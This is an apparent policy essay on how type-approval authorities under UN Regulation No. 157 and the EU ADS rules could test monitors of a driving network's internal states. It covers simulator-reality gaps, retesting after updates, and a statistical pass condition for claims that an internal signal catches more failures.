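The current tests check only loosely for needless braking. Assessors judge, at least qualitatively, whether a lane-keeping system brakes for no reason on the road. The European Commission gives the example of a vehicle that blocks its lane because it makes too many emergency stops. In the manhole-cover test, a car fails if it brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared, so a needless stop at 4 would not fail it.

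Road tests cannot do the same for deaths. The EU rules mention one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target for the ADS. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the formula above. Evidence that a monitor prevents fatal crashes will therefore have to come mainly from simulation and from cars already in use.

### When simulated images look right but the network reacts differently

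Under No. 157 and the EU rules, manufacturers may use simulation for scenarios that are difficult to test physically, but not to replace the required physical tests. They must show that the simulated results agree with physical ones. This agreement is not enough for a monitor of internal states, because simulated images may produce activations that real ones never would. The monitor might then raise false alarms that occur only in the simulator, or miss failures on the road that it would catch in simulation.

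Two images can look alike and still affect a network differently. Ghalan and colleagues tried to imitate the CARLA simulator's fog with a standard optical formula. On the road area of the image, the formula accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in CARLA's fog images, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. The researchers abandoned the formula, and formulas for night driving failed in the same way.

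Simulators can also give different results for the same test. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. The paper proposes searching for failures in several simulators at once. On average, 70 per cent of the failures found this way occurred across simulators, compared with 47 per cent of those found with a single simulator.

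These experiments measured steering and driving, not internal states, and neither compared a simulator with a real road. But if a network without memory steers differently in response to two images, its internal states must differ too. They can also differ when the steering is identical, so comparing only the car's behaviour will miss some of these differences.

For a direct check, the manufacturer would record a real drive on a test track, recreate it in the simulator with the same positions and lighting, and run the network on both sets of images. The manufacturer would then train a small classifier to predict whether an internal state came from a real or a simulated image. An AUROC close to 0.5 on new drives would mean that this classifier could not reliably distinguish the two.

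A high AUROC would not necessarily rule out the simulator, because the difference between real and simulated frames might not affect the monitor. The manufacturer should therefore also compare the monitor's alarms on real frames and matching simulated ones. If the monitor raised an alarm in 1 per cent of the real frames and 8 per cent of the simulated ones, the simulator would be unsuitable for measuring false alarms. The manufacturer should also make this comparison for failures that testers can safely stage on a track, because a simulator may reproduce normal driving well but failures badly.

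The EU rules already require manufacturers to justify how much difference between simulation and reality they accept. An authority could ask for the comparison of internal states as part of that justification. For the new UN rules, UNECE could add the comparison as an example of evidence in its *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which covers both the credibility of simulations and confirmatory tests.

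### Retesting the monitor after an update

A software update can invalidate a monitor even if the car drives as before. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a normally distributed internal value is more than three standard deviations above its training average. At 20 frames a second, it flags about 97 frames an hour in normal driving. If retraining the network raises the average of that value by one standard deviation, the same monitor flags about 1,640 an hour. Lowering the average would make the monitor miss failures it used to catch.

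Under the EU rules, a manufacturer must comply with UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates, to show that its update procedures for the ADS are effective. An identifier records which software is relevant to the approval. If a new version changes how a unit functions for the purposes of the regulation, its identification must change.

Approval checks would flag a new driving network, but the monitor's software might be unchanged, so a manufacturer could argue that its earlier test results for the monitor still apply. The approval documents should therefore list the network and its monitor as a pair, so that a change to either requires new evidence for both.

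Repeating 3,000 hours of driving after every update would be slow, but much of the testing needs no new driving. The manufacturer can keep the original camera data from normal drives and run the new network and monitor on it. It can also repeat the fault-injection tests in the simulator. It would then need fewer new drives, mainly to check situations in which the updated network drives differently from the old one.

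### Objections and a pass condition

If a test set a limit on the score, manufacturers might train their networks to keep it low. The tests above instead compare alarms with what happens to the car. The authority can also keep its choice of scenarios and disturbances secret until the test. Manufacturers could still tune their networks to the test, but they would find it harder to pass without a monitor that works.

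Tests may also tie manufacturers to one type of network. Logging alarm times and counting false stops do not, since both work with any monitor. Fault injection is more likely to, because it requires access to particular values inside the network. The manufacturer could propose injection points and explain which failures the disturbances represent, and the authority could choose among those points. A system with a different architecture would need different injection points but would have to meet the same limits on missed failures and false alarms.

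Changing only No. 157 could also leave out many future cars. UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from No. 157 if an authority has approved them under the new ADS regulation. The ADS regulation relies less on fixed tests, so regulators would have to introduce the same methods through its guidance on confirmatory tests.

The most serious objection is that monitoring outputs may be enough. In the audit by Advani and colleagues, adding internal states produced no detectable improvement in monitors that already used the outputs and, for the planner, the car's motion. On that evidence, an authority has no basis for requiring every manufacturer to monitor internal states.

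When a manufacturer claims in its safety case that an internal signal makes the car safer, the signal's added value should still matter. The manufacturer would submit one monitor with the signal and one without it, and testers would compare them as in the closed-loop experiment proposed earlier. The claim would pass if the 95 per cent interval for the additional share of failures caught with the signal lay entirely above zero.

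Suppose the test contains 400 independent failures. Both monitors catch 268 of them, the monitor with the internal signal alone catches another 40, and the other monitor alone catches 12. The internal signal raises the share caught from 70 to 77 per cent. The interval for this gain is about 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so the claim passes. With only 100 failures in the same proportions, the interval would be twice as wide and its lower end would be barely above zero.

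If the claim fails, the manufacturer can still use the simpler monitor, as long as it meets the limits on missed failures and false stops. The authority would then not need to ask for the internal signal.
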